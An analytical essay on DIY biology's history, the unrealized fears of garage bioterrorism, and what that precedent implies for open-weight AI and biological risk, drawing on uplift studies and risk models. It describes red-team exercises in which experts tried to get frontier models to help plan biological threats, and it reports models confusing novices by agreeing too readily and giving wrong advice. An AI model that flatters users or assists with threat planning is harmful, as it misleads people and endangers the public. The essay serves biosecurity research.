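# DIY Biology's Codes of Ethics and the Garage Bioterror That Did Not Come, as a Precedent for Open-Source AI

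## The DIY biology movement and the fear of garage bioterrorism

In DIY biology, or DIYbio, amateurs and trained people working in their own time do biological experiments outside universities, companies and government laboratories. It became a movement in the United States and Europe in the late 2000s, once second-hand equipment and made-to-order DNA were cheap enough for hobbyists to try simple genetic engineering. Journalists and security experts warned that somebody in a garage might build a biological weapon or let a dangerous organism escape. Members of the movement drafted two codes of ethics in 2011.

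The warnings about garage biology and the hobbyists' codes of ethics are now relevant to a dispute about open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If the warnings were overblown, warnings about these models might be too, and if hobbyist biologists could govern themselves, perhaps the people who build on open-weight models can as well. Both inferences depend on what people actually feared and how much anyone knew about the hobbyists.

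### From Carlson's garage to community labs

Rob Carlson, an early promoter of DIY biology, had worked closely with the first practitioners of synthetic biology, the field that tries to make living things easier to engineer. *Life Hackers* (Ledford, 2010) quotes his 2005 declaration in *Wired* magazine that "the era of garage biology is upon us". That year he set up a laboratory in his garage. He told Ledford that, having made the prediction, he thought he should do the experiment. *Seven Myths & Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, adds that he hoped to build a company on the results. Like the other early DIY biologists, he was a professional working at home.

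DIYbio.org, the network that organized the movement, began in a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to the organization's own history, *About DIYbio.org*, about 25 people met in a back room there on May 24, 2008, to ask whether molecular biology could be a hobby. The founders, Jason Bobe and Mackenzie Cowell, came from synthetic biology. Bobe worked for the Harvard bioengineer George Church, and Cowell for iGEM, a contest in which student teams engineer organisms. Cowell asked the meeting whether DIYbio.org could be "the Homebrew Computer Club of biology", after the 1970s hobby club where early personal computers first appeared. In April 2009, iGEM's organizers barred amateurs from the contest, citing liability for safety.

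Grushkin and colleagues write that the 2008 recession helped the movement because shrinking biotechnology firms sold used equipment at prices hobbyists could afford, and skilled people hurt by the downturn took an interest. DNA had also become affordable. By 2008, companies were charging about 30 cents per base pair (one letter of the genetic code) for made-to-order DNA, according to *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014), so a short, thousand-letter gene cost about $300. The price then barely changed for years, although policy papers at the time often assumed it would keep falling.

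Within about two years, hobbyists were pooling money for community labs, which were shared laboratories open to the public. Genspace in Brooklyn was the first in the United States, according to Kuiken's *DIYbio*, and another followed in Sunnyvale, California. Membership cost roughly $85 to $100 a month. The work was mostly modest, such as extracting DNA from fruit, making bacteria glow, and identifying species from traces of DNA. Some of the more useful results were instruments, such as a $600 kit for copying DNA at a time when a commercial machine cost over $2,000. By 2013 Europe and North America had at least 14 community labs.

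Laboratories grade their containment by biosafety level (BSL), from 1 to 4. Most community labs kept to BSL 1, at which people work on an open bench with organisms that do not cause disease. BSL 2 covers pathogens of moderate risk, and BSL 3 and 4 are for the most lethal and contagious ones. Biosafety means preventing accidents with biological material, while biosecurity means preventing its deliberate misuse. One biosecurity measure is gene synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer placing it.

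### Three fears under one headline

Talk of garage bioterrorism ran together three fears:

- (a) Hobbyists would attack people. Someone in the movement would deliberately make and use a biological weapon.
- (b) The tools and skills that hobbyists spread would reach terrorists, who need have no connection with the movement.
- (c) Hobbyists would cause accidents, by infecting themselves and others or by releasing an engineered organism into the environment.

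These fears need different evidence. A count of what hobbyists do is good evidence about accidents. It is weaker evidence about attacks by hobbyists, because one attacker is enough, and almost no evidence about fear (b), because the dangerous person may never have joined any group.

### The warnings from experts and the press

Experts began to worry about DIY biology before there was much of a movement. In *The Promise and Perils of Synthetic Biology* (2006), the biosecurity specialists Tucker and Zilinskas described two scenarios that concerned them. One involved a "lone operator", a highly trained biologist with a grudge. The other involved a biohacker. They thought that as kits and training reached colleges and perhaps high schools, a "hacker culture" might emerge, "increasing the risk of reckless or malevolent experimentation". That phrase combines recklessness, which is fear (c), and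 malevolence, which is fear (a), into a single risk. Tucker and Zilinskas nonetheless concluded that synthetic biology was unlikely to increase the threat of bioterrorism dramatically, because turning a pathogen into a weapon still takes much more work.

In *Diffusion of synthetic biology* (2008), Schmidt was most concerned about accidents. Schmidt, who led a European project on the field's ethical and social issues, argued that "de-skilling", a steady reduction in the training needed to engineer biology, would bring both a wave of innovation and "unprecedented safety challenges". Jefferson and colleagues quote him imagining a world where "practically anybody with an average IQ" could create new organisms at home. According to The Tech's *As Synthetic Biology Becomes Affordable, Amateur Labs Thrive* (2008), Tom Knight, an MIT researcher who was cofounding a synthetic biology company, likewise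 saw a big opportunity in biohacking but asked how anyone could regulate it so that people "don't cause havoc".

Fears (a) and (b) both depend on whether de-skilling was really happening. The argument that it was not is based on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to write down. Jefferson and colleagues cite hobbyists in Manchester who found that handling the pipette was the hardest part of a routine exercise. The more experienced among them had taken weeks to master it. In *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?*, Tucker (2011) described scholars as divided over de-skilling and treated the question as central to judging the security risk.

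Little of this reached the newspapers. In May 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* ran a story about Katherine Aull, a 23-year-old who was engineering bacteria in the closet of her Cambridge apartment in the hope of helping cancer research. Her DNA-copying machine had cost $59 on eBay. The excerpt in Splice Today's *Young Frankenstein* (2009) includes the question "But are biohackers a threat to national security?" The question arose from a phone call to Aull from Nils Gilman, a consultant for a branch of the US government that he would not name. According to another excerpt, in Technoccult's *In Attics and Closets, ‘Biohackers’ Discover Their Inner Frankenstein* (2009), his client's actual concern was whether biohackers' gadgets and methods could create dangerous pathogens "in the wrong hands". That is fear (b), but someone who read only the headline would have associated the threat with hobbyists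 like Aull.

The science writer Carl Zimmer (2009) objected at once. In *The Worry of Biohacking*, he complained that the story set out to make readers anxious and left out the one time the authorities had arrested and charged somebody for biohacking. That person was the artist Steven Kurtz, whose treatment Zimmer called Kafkaesque.

Three years later Zimmer covered a scare himself, for *The New York Times*, under the headline "Amateurs Are New Fear in Creating Mutant Virus". Researchers had produced variants of H5N1 bird flu that spread among mammals, and scientists were arguing over whether journals should publish the work. Zimmer (2012) quoted Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, a member of the board that had initially advised against publication, as saying "I worry about the garage scientist". Osterholm feared that someone curious to see if it could be done would release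 the virus by accident, which is fear (c). The article was more balanced than its headline, and also quoted people from the DIY biology movement. Ellen Jorgensen, the president of Genspace, who had worked with viruses for her doctorate, compared growing them to becoming a four-star chef, which she doubted anyone could do from reading. "People overestimate our technological abilities and underestimate our ethics," said Bobe. Todd Kuiken of the Wilson Center replied separately in *What's the Risk Associated with Citizen Scientists?*, which put the biosecurity risk from amateurs at "little to none".

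In November 2012, *The Atlantic* published the purest version of fear (a). In "Hacking the President's DNA", Andrew Hessel and Marc Goodman imagined anonymous biohackers in 2016 whose virus would pass harmlessly through the population until it reached the president and killed him. Grushkin and colleagues write that the magazine "predicted" this. But in its own summary, the magazine wrote only that such personalized weapons "may" come in the "not-too-distant future".

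### What the 2008 commission forecast

The most official of the warnings came from a congressional commission, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism. *World at Risk*, its 2008 report, said that unless the world acted decisively and urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction "somewhere in the world" by the end of 2013. The commission thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one, but it did not specifically forecast a biological attack or an attack on the United States. Grushkin and colleagues made a larger error with this warning when they wrote that the commission had predicted a bioterrorist attack on the United States by 2013.

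The commissioners also did not base their forecast on hobbyists. The Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism (2010) later listed four grounds for it: evidence that terrorists were seeking weapons of mass destruction, how well those weapons suited terrorist tactics, the reach and organization of groups like al Qaeda, and the worldwide spread of nuclear material and biological technology. Only the last resembles fear (b), and it concerns technology in general. In *World at Risk*, the commissioners accepted that no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. They worried much more about trained biologists turning to terrorism than about terrorists learning biology.

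The forecast had critics from the start. Representative Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism risk, said it was time "to retire the fear card". Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, said the forecast depended on a government estimate under which an attack could be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people", according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. With so broad a definition of an attack, the forecast could fail or come true without anyone learning much about garage biology.

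### Vigilance without new rules

Carlson noted in *Garage Innovation* that the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues took up synthetic biology as its first task in 2010. Bobe testified before it that September. In their December report, the commissioners recommended no new regulations and called for "prudent vigilance", meaning that lawmakers should watch the field closely enough to know when new safety rules were needed. They were warm toward the hobbyists. In a passage that *About DIYbio.org* reproduces, they called such collaborations "commendable" and wrote that science and its oversight do not belong exclusively to experts. Grushkin described the government's attitude as "watch but don't touch" in Vice's *For the Most Part, DIY Biologists Are Not Working on Creating Pandemics*.

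George Church, Bobe's employer, wanted more than that and proposed licenses for DIY synthetic biologists. He had already argued, in a DNA synthesis proposal quoted by Jefferson and colleagues, that misuse was unlikely but could be worse than that of chemical or nuclear weapons, because organisms spread and evolve by themselves. Opponents of tighter oversight replied that it could drive hobbyists to work in secret, where nobody would notice a mistake. A license might well reduce accidents among people who apply for one, but it would do little about fear (b), because a terrorist using borrowed methods would not apply.

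### The Wilson Center survey

Until 2013, people on both sides argued with almost no data about the hobbyists. From January to March of that year, Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet ran the first survey of the community, an online questionnaire of 26 questions. They found respondents through the DIYbio.org message board, the online forums of community labs and hackerspaces (shared workshops, mostly for electronics), and the movement's leaders. The survey received answers from 359 people, roughly one in ten of the 3,000 to 4,000 they estimated were in the community.

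Only 8% of respondents, 23 people, worked exclusively at home, which did not fit the picture of the lone tinkerer. The rest did at least some of their work in community labs, hackerspaces or professional laboratories. Their skills were mostly basic. In the previous two years, 13% had synthesized a gene and 45% had added a gene to bacteria, which could be done with a mail-order kit. Of the 210 who answered a question about organisms, 12 had used BSL 2 organisms. Most of that work involved human cell lines, which do not cause disease but can carry pathogens. The survey data did not show exactly what the 12 had done, or where.

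This is decent evidence about accidents, since organisms that cannot make anyone ill are unlikely to cause a serious one. The risk from releasing organisms into the environment was less clear. A California group had just raised almost $500,000 from the public to make a glowing plant, and had offered seeds to more than 6,000 backers. Grushkin and colleagues noted that the seeds fell outside federal oversight, but still rated the environmental risk from hobbyists as low.

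The survey is much weaker evidence about attacks. Its respondents were volunteers recruited through the movement's own channels, so a loner who avoided message boards would probably never have seen the questionnaire. Someone planning an attack would have been unlikely to fill it in honestly. Even if the 359 respondents had been a perfectly random sample and none of them meant any harm, a community of this size could still include two or three dozen malicious people at the usual 95% confidence level. And 82% of respondents lived in the United States, with 1% in Asia, so the results mostly describe American DIY biology.

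However, 19% of respondents had a doctorate, and 28% did at least some of their work in an academic, corporate or government laboratory. Trained people are less likely to cause accidents, but they are also the people the 2008 commission was worried about.

The authors also had a stake in the answer. Grushkin had founded Genspace, as Vice pointed out, Bobe helped with the questions, and Kuiken had already dismissed the risk in public. This doesn't make the figures wrong. On fear (b), the authors described how community labs screened newcomers and kept in touch with the FBI, but conceded that these measures might not stop a determined person from misusing skills learned in the labs.

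Grushkin and colleagues wrote that the fear of hobbyists unleashing an epidemic was unfounded "at present", but they thought it almost certain that the community would become more skilled. They asked policymakers to work out with the hobbyists when oversight should change, and expected a turning point once anyone could synthesize long stretches of DNA. In the meantime, they advised against projecting the risks more than five to seven years ahead. Counted from 2013, that period ended between 2018 and 2020.

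## Whether the feared attacks happened, and why

No DIY biologist or community lab is known to have carried out or plotted a biological attack between the founding of DIYbio.org in 2008 and late 2026, so fear (a), attacks by hobbyists, has not come true. There is also no known case of fear (b), a terrorist using skills or tools from the movement, though such a link would be easy to miss. Fear (c), accidents, came true only in small ways. Hobbyists took risks with their own bodies and one company shipped contaminated kits, but no known outbreak or lasting environmental damage followed.

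The claim that no DIY biologist is known to have carried out an attack rests on a few general tallies of bioterrorism. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. Jefferson and colleagues counted three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people, two of them by cults. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University put the number of bioattacks in all of history at less than a couple of dozen. None of the cases these sources describe involved a DIY biologist. But nobody compiled the tallies to check on DIY biologists, and they would probably miss a plot that police stopped quietly or an attack that doctors mistook for natural disease.

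### What happened instead

The anthrax letters, sent seven years before DIYbio.org existed, made at least 22 people ill and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, a trained insider carried out the worst biological attack in modern American history, and the 2008 commission worried more about such people than about amateurs.

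People who make ricin at home come closer to the feared garage bioterrorist, but ricin is a plant toxin that cannot spread from person to person and can be made without genetic engineering. Olvera mentions two attempts to poison people with ricin letters, neither of which killed anyone. Authorities have also foiled ricin plots. In 2018, for example, German police arrested a supporter of Islamic State who had made ricin in his Cologne apartment. Some people do try to make biological poisons at home, but no link between these cases and DIY biology has come to light.

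In 2017, scientists built a horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA that had cost about $100,000, according to Transformer. Horsepox is harmless to humans but closely related to smallpox, so the result alarmed security experts. The scientists were professional virologists with a university laboratory, so their work is evidence of what specialists could do by then, but little evidence of what hobbyists could do.

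The movement's own troubles were smaller. Josiah Zayner, a biohacker in California, raised more than $62,000 from the public to sell home kits for CRISPR, a gene-editing method. Scientific American's *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* (2016) criticized his fundraising video for showing laboratory samples next to food in a refrigerator. In 2017, Bavarian authorities reported disease-causing bacteria in his company's kits, which should have contained only a harmless laboratory strain. European health officials judged the risk low. Zayner also injected himself in public with DNA meant to alter a muscle gene, and a few other biohackers tried similar things. They endangered themselves, but injected DNA of this sort does not spread to other people.

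The glowing plant's seeds had worried critics in 2013, but the company behind the project gave up in 2017 without delivering any. The project therefore never tested whether a hobbyist's organism could do harm outdoors.

### The Las Vegas house

In January 2026, police in Las Vegas searched a house after a tip that it contained a biological laboratory. They sent a robot in first. Associated Press (2026) reported that officers found refrigerators with vials of unknown liquids and took the property manager into custody, and that the authorities saw no threat to the public.

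The federal charge that followed was over guns the manager could not legally own, which searchers had found at his own home, according to ABC News' *Property manager arrested in connection with possible Las Vegas bio lab* (2026). *Feds drop case against man arrested in Las Vegas biolab investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors later dropped the charge, writing that "the interests of justice require dismissal". The manager still faced a county charge of improperly disposing of hazardous waste, according to KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped* (2026).

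The house belonged to Jia Bei Zhu, who had been in custody since 2023 over an unlicensed laboratory in Reedley, California. His lawyer denied that Zhu had any connection to a laboratory in Las Vegas. In 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on 12 counts, for selling more than a million faulty COVID tests and lying to regulators. Investigators at Reedley had reported at least 20 infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis, and a freezer labeled "Ebola", according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). But three federal agencies found that the pathogens and toxins at Zhu's company came from a failed attempt to manufacture the tests and posed no risk to humans, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*. In October 2026 his sentencing was set for December 14, after a hearing on his request for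 a new trial.

None of the charges in either place alleges a biological weapon, and none of these reports connects Zhu or the house to DIY biology. The Las Vegas house is weak evidence that a person can now set up a working laboratory at home, because KTNV was still calling the materials "suspected" months after the search. Some commentators nonetheless treat it as proof. Reedley is more worrying, because Zhu's company kept pathogens in unsuitable buildings for years and came to light through a customer's lawsuit and a stray garden hose.

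### Rival explanations for the absence of attacks

One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to commit a biological attack. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity professionals for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, reports that they consider biological agents poor weapons. An attacker cannot aim a virus or time its effects, and may infect his own side. Guns and bombs are cheaper and more predictable. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet nobody has surpassed the anthrax letters. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* gathers accounts from Swiss scientists at more than 30 academic institutes. Only one reported involvement in a case of suspected deliberate misuse.

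*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It attributes the rarity of attacks mostly to technological limits and holds that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. Who is right depends partly on how many people already have the means. Olvera asked two experts how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND, a research organization, estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, while Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher, estimated 40 to 70. If thousands of people could already attack and haven't, as Sharkey's estimate implies, lack of motive must explain a lot. But if Montague's estimate is right, attacks would be rare even if malice were fairly common.

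The second explanation is difficulty, and Jefferson and colleagues made the fullest case for it. They examined five "myths", by which they meant misleading assumptions and not necessarily falsehoods:

1. Synthetic biology is de-skilling biology, which makes it easier for terrorists to exploit.
2. The DIY biology community could give terrorists knowledge, tools and equipment.
3. Cheaper made-to-order DNA will make it easier for terrorists to create dangerous agents.
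4. Synthetic biology could produce radically new pathogens.
5. Terrorists want biological weapons in order to kill on a massive scale.

Their main reply to the second of these, which is fear (b), is that tacit knowledge does not come with the equipment. Some of that knowledge is spread across a team, with each member knowing part of the work. They cite a study of a student team in the iGEM contest, in which one member hoped to learn laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks because even the basics took too long. They also cite Kathleen Vogel's interviews with the scientists who synthesized poliovirus in 2002. Vogel found that their success had depended on craft techniques whose difficulty was not apparent from the published instructions.

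Jefferson and colleagues' most telling case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, a 200-square-meter laboratory and equipment that few hobbyists could get. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents, and made nobody ill. The cult clearly had a motive, so the difficulty of the task must explain its failure. But this case concerns mass-casualty weapons, and Jefferson and colleagues accepted that most leading experts considered the risk of a small biological attack "very real and very present".

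A third possibility is that screening and policing worked. Many DNA companies check orders voluntarily, and the FBI cultivated contacts in community labs and introduced members to local police and fire departments. KQED's *If You're Scared About DIY Bio Labs, Read This Story* (2016) reports that the directors of such labs also watch what people bring in and take out. These measures may have deterred someone without leaving any trace. If they had stopped many plots, though, some arrests of hobbyists would probably have become public. Screening also had gaps. Transformer reported in early 2026 that no American law required it. The Reedley case also gives reason to doubt that the authorities would notice a quiet laboratory.

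Finally, too little time may have passed to judge the fears. Jefferson and colleagues quote a 2007 report for the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research center, according to which making a virus from scratch was "relatively difficult" but might within ten years become easier than getting one by other means. On that timetable, the danger would have begun only around 2017, so the movement's first nine years would hardly test whether the fears were justified.

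Difficulty and lack of motive probably matter most. Both help explain why biological attacks were already rare before anyone screened DNA orders or opened a community lab. Screening can explain only why attacks remained rare after it began.

### Whether community labs and kits erode the barriers

Biological work can become easier. People acquire tacit knowledge by working next to someone who has it, and community labs put novices next to trained biologists. DIYbio.org's directory now lists 64 such labs worldwide, far more than in 2013, although several in Britain have closed. Kits replace some of the skill needed, and cheap equipment lowers the cost. In 2009, Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, two political scientists whom Jefferson and colleagues quote, described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

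In Scientific American, a writer who had helped run the workshops behind the 2011 codes countered that having materials is different from knowing how to use them. He observed that gene-editing components were already available to hobbyists in 2016, but none of the projects at community labs in Brooklyn, Baltimore and Paris needed them. He was hardly neutral, but the observation is specific enough to take seriously. The basic work that hobbyists learn in these labs removes a would-be attacker's first obstacles but not the later ones, and how much this matters depends on how many obstacles there are.

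### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple model to compare biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments. In the model, an actor has to get through every step in a chain of intention, idea, data, live material, testing and release. "Power" means anything that helps an actor do this, such as money, skill and staff.

Let *s(x)* be the chance that an actor with power *x* completes one step. This chance follows an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near one. If there are *N* equally hard and independent steps, the chance of completing them all is *s(x)* multiplied by itself *N* times. With *n(x)* actors at that level of power, the expected number of releases is:

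*E(x) = n(x) × s(x)^N*

The number of actors follows a power law, with very many weak ones and very few strong ones. The outcome depends on whether the weak actors' numbers outweigh the strong actors' ability. The following figures are invented and assume that everyone in each group tries once.

| Steps in the chain | 10,000 biohackers, 10% success per step | 500 postdocs, 30% per step | 10 governments, 90% per step |
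|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 45 | 8.1 |

When a release requires six steps, only ten governments account for nearly all the expected releases, but when it requires two, biohackers account for most. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general conclusion, that a powerful actor is probably responsible if an event occurs, but weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. A kit or service that removes whole steps could therefore shift the risk toward biohackers much faster than growth in the number of hobbyists would.

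In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that finding out how a new organism would spread in the world is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. Since that takes testing on a scale no hobbyist could afford, he concludes that poorly resourced attackers cannot create a new agent capable of global catastrophe, and that nobody is likely to create one by accident. He presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors make up most of the danger. In their abstract, they say nearly the opposite, so the disagreement is smaller than he suggests. His argument also applies only to agents capable of global catastrophe, so it doesn't rule out attacks on the scale of the anthrax letters.

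### What 18 years without an attack can show

Suppose that attacks by DIY biologists occur at random, at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The chance of seeing none in 18 years is *e^(−18r)*. To find the highest rate that the record allows at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

*e^(−18r) = 0.05, so 18r ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/18 ≈ 0.17*

The absence of such attacks from 2008 to 2026 is thus compatible with a rate of up to about one every six years. This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower. But it's a high limit for something that might kill many people. If the chance of an attack were 1% a year, there would be an 83% chance of seeing none in 18 years.

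If the rate of attacks has been rising, the inference is even weaker, because the early, safer years are then weaker evidence about the present. If the rate had climbed in a straight line from zero in 2008, the limit for 2026 would be twice as high, about 0.33 attacks a year. If it had doubled every four years, the limit would be about 0.54, or more than one attack every two years. There is some reason to expect a rise. KQED reported that participants in a 2016 workshop found self-regulation in community labs to be working well, but thought an "unfortunate incident" would become more likely as the community grew.

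Other evidence narrows the range. The 2013 survey found mostly basic skills, and Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests that even rich and determined groups struggle. There has been one fatal bioterrorist attack by anyone in roughly 40 years, which gives an upper limit of about 0.12 fatal attacks a year, again assuming a constant rate. Because that count covers all attackers, it is relevant to fear (b) as well as fear (a). But the limit depends more heavily on the assumption that the 1980s resemble the present.

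## What the unrealized fears show about open-weight AI

The history of DIY biology suggests an argument for worrying less about open-weight models. It has six steps:

1. Experts warned that wider access to biology would bring attacks by amateurs.
2. Access widened.
3. No such attacks came.
4. They did not come because information was never the main obstacle.
5. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mostly supplies information.
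6. So warnings that open-weight models will enable biological attacks deserve the same doubt.

The first three steps are roughly right, although the most official warnings were mainly about trained biologists and access widened only modestly. The argument depends mainly on steps 4 and 5. The precedent applies fairly well to open-weight AI if attacks were rare because few people want to commit one, since downloading a model doesn't give anyone a motive. If they were rare because laboratory work is hard to learn, it applies only as long as models do little to help people learn it.

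### Who makes the argument

The link from DIY biology to AI is clearest in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues. They reviewed research on whether chatbots could help an attacker find information and whether specialized biological models could help an attacker design something dangerous, and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern. Even if chatbots made information easier to get, they wrote, "formidable barriers to entry" remained, including equipment, materials and laboratory skill. For this they cited the 2013 survey of hobbyists by Grushkin and colleagues and the article on five myths by Jefferson and colleagues.

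Peppin and colleagues used two of the main skeptical works about garage biology to support skepticism about AI, but only as evidence that laboratory work is hard. They did not discuss DIY biology or argue that the new fears would go unrealized because the old ones had. They were also more cautious than the six steps above, describing biological harm from AI as "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and warning that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Three of the 13 authors worked at Cohere and one at Mistral AI, companies that release open-weight models.

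Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, argues more directly from past alarms in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She writes that since the 1980s people have expected each new technology, including DNA synthesis, CRISPR and now AI, to remove the need for expertise. She doesn't mention DIY biology or open-weight models, so her argument is a parallel one. These false alarms are a good reason to ask for evidence about AI in particular.

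In 2024 there was little evidence on whether AI models helped people carry out biological attacks. Peppin and colleagues relied mostly on exercises in which people planned an attack on paper. Access to a model gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone in either RAND's exercise, which had 45 participants, or OpenAI's, which had 100. They knew of no study that had tested whether better information led to success in the later stages of an attack.

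### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, though only for laboratory work. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a stand-in virus that is not known to cause disease. Everyone had the internet, and about half, chosen at random, also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The aim was to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone.

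Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit.

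This gives some support to step 4, because access to very knowledgeable models did not turn novices into virologists, but the support is weaker than the headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that about 19% of one group and 40% of the other would finish. So few did that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

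The researchers had expected participants to have difficulty keeping human cells alive, because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor. Yet 55% of the participants without models succeeded, as did 69% of those with them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some practical skills are apparently easier to learn from video than the literature on tacit knowledge implies.

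*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by a team from RAND and the pandemic-risk nonprofit SecureBio, reexamined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focused on a task that required choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so hands-on skill looked like the bottleneck. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt. Among those 29, the success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

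The 29 may already have been more capable than the rest, so 41% is best read as an upper limit. Still, the models had often given wrong advice, which novices have trouble noticing. For this task, poor information was a large part of the obstacle, contrary to step 4. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size using these newer models, so the best evidence on novices is more than a year out of date.

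### Much larger gains on computer-based tasks

Models help novices far more with work done on a computer than with physical laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). According to Scale AI, which took part in the study, they also did better than specialists on several of the tests. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with the laboratory trial, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

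Some computer-based tests do cover practical skill. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of troubleshooting problems that expert virologists find hard even with the internet. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts, Transformer reported. Experts scored only 21.1% on the questions without images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also notes that the test does not measure whether anyone succeeds in a laboratory. That limitation matters because o3 was one of the models available to Active Site's novices, who gained little from it.

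Open-weight models have reached a similar standard. Code World Model, Meta's open-weight programming model, scored roughly as well as human experts on the virology test and a related test about human pathogens. Other open-source models did at least as well, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). So anyone can already download a model that roughly matches experts on these tests. It is unknown whether such a model would help a novice in the lab more than the closed models did in 2025.

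People with training may gain more. Transformer described exercises in which Google and Anthropic asked experts to try to get Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to help plan biological threats. Models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices, partly by agreeing with them too readily and leaving out detail. The absence of attacks by amateurs is therefore poor evidence about what a trained biologist could do with such help.

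Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, describe a common division of the risks. Chatbots "raise the floor" by making knowledge accessible to novices, and specialized biological models "raise the ceiling" on what experts can do. The fears about garage biology concerned the floor, so the precedent offers little evidence about the ceiling. Most specialized models are already open-source, and Transformer reported that researchers had found no correlation between how open such a tool is and how easily it could be misused, which means developers were no more likely to withhold the riskier tools.

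### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio dispute the idea that a would-be attacker's inexperience will keep people safe. They argue that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so the years it takes to become an expert offer little protection.

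Jia and colleagues take part of their evidence from DIY biology, citing amateurs in community labs and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Skeptics used the modest work of hobbyists to show how far amateurs were from anything dangerous, while Jia and colleagues use the same sort of work to show how quickly amateurs learn. The examples show that basic skills are within reach, but not that basic skills are enough, and the essay leaves AI's effect on these barriers for a later one. Another SecureBio piece, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, is more tentative and treats how much expertise is truly impossible to write down as an open empirical question.

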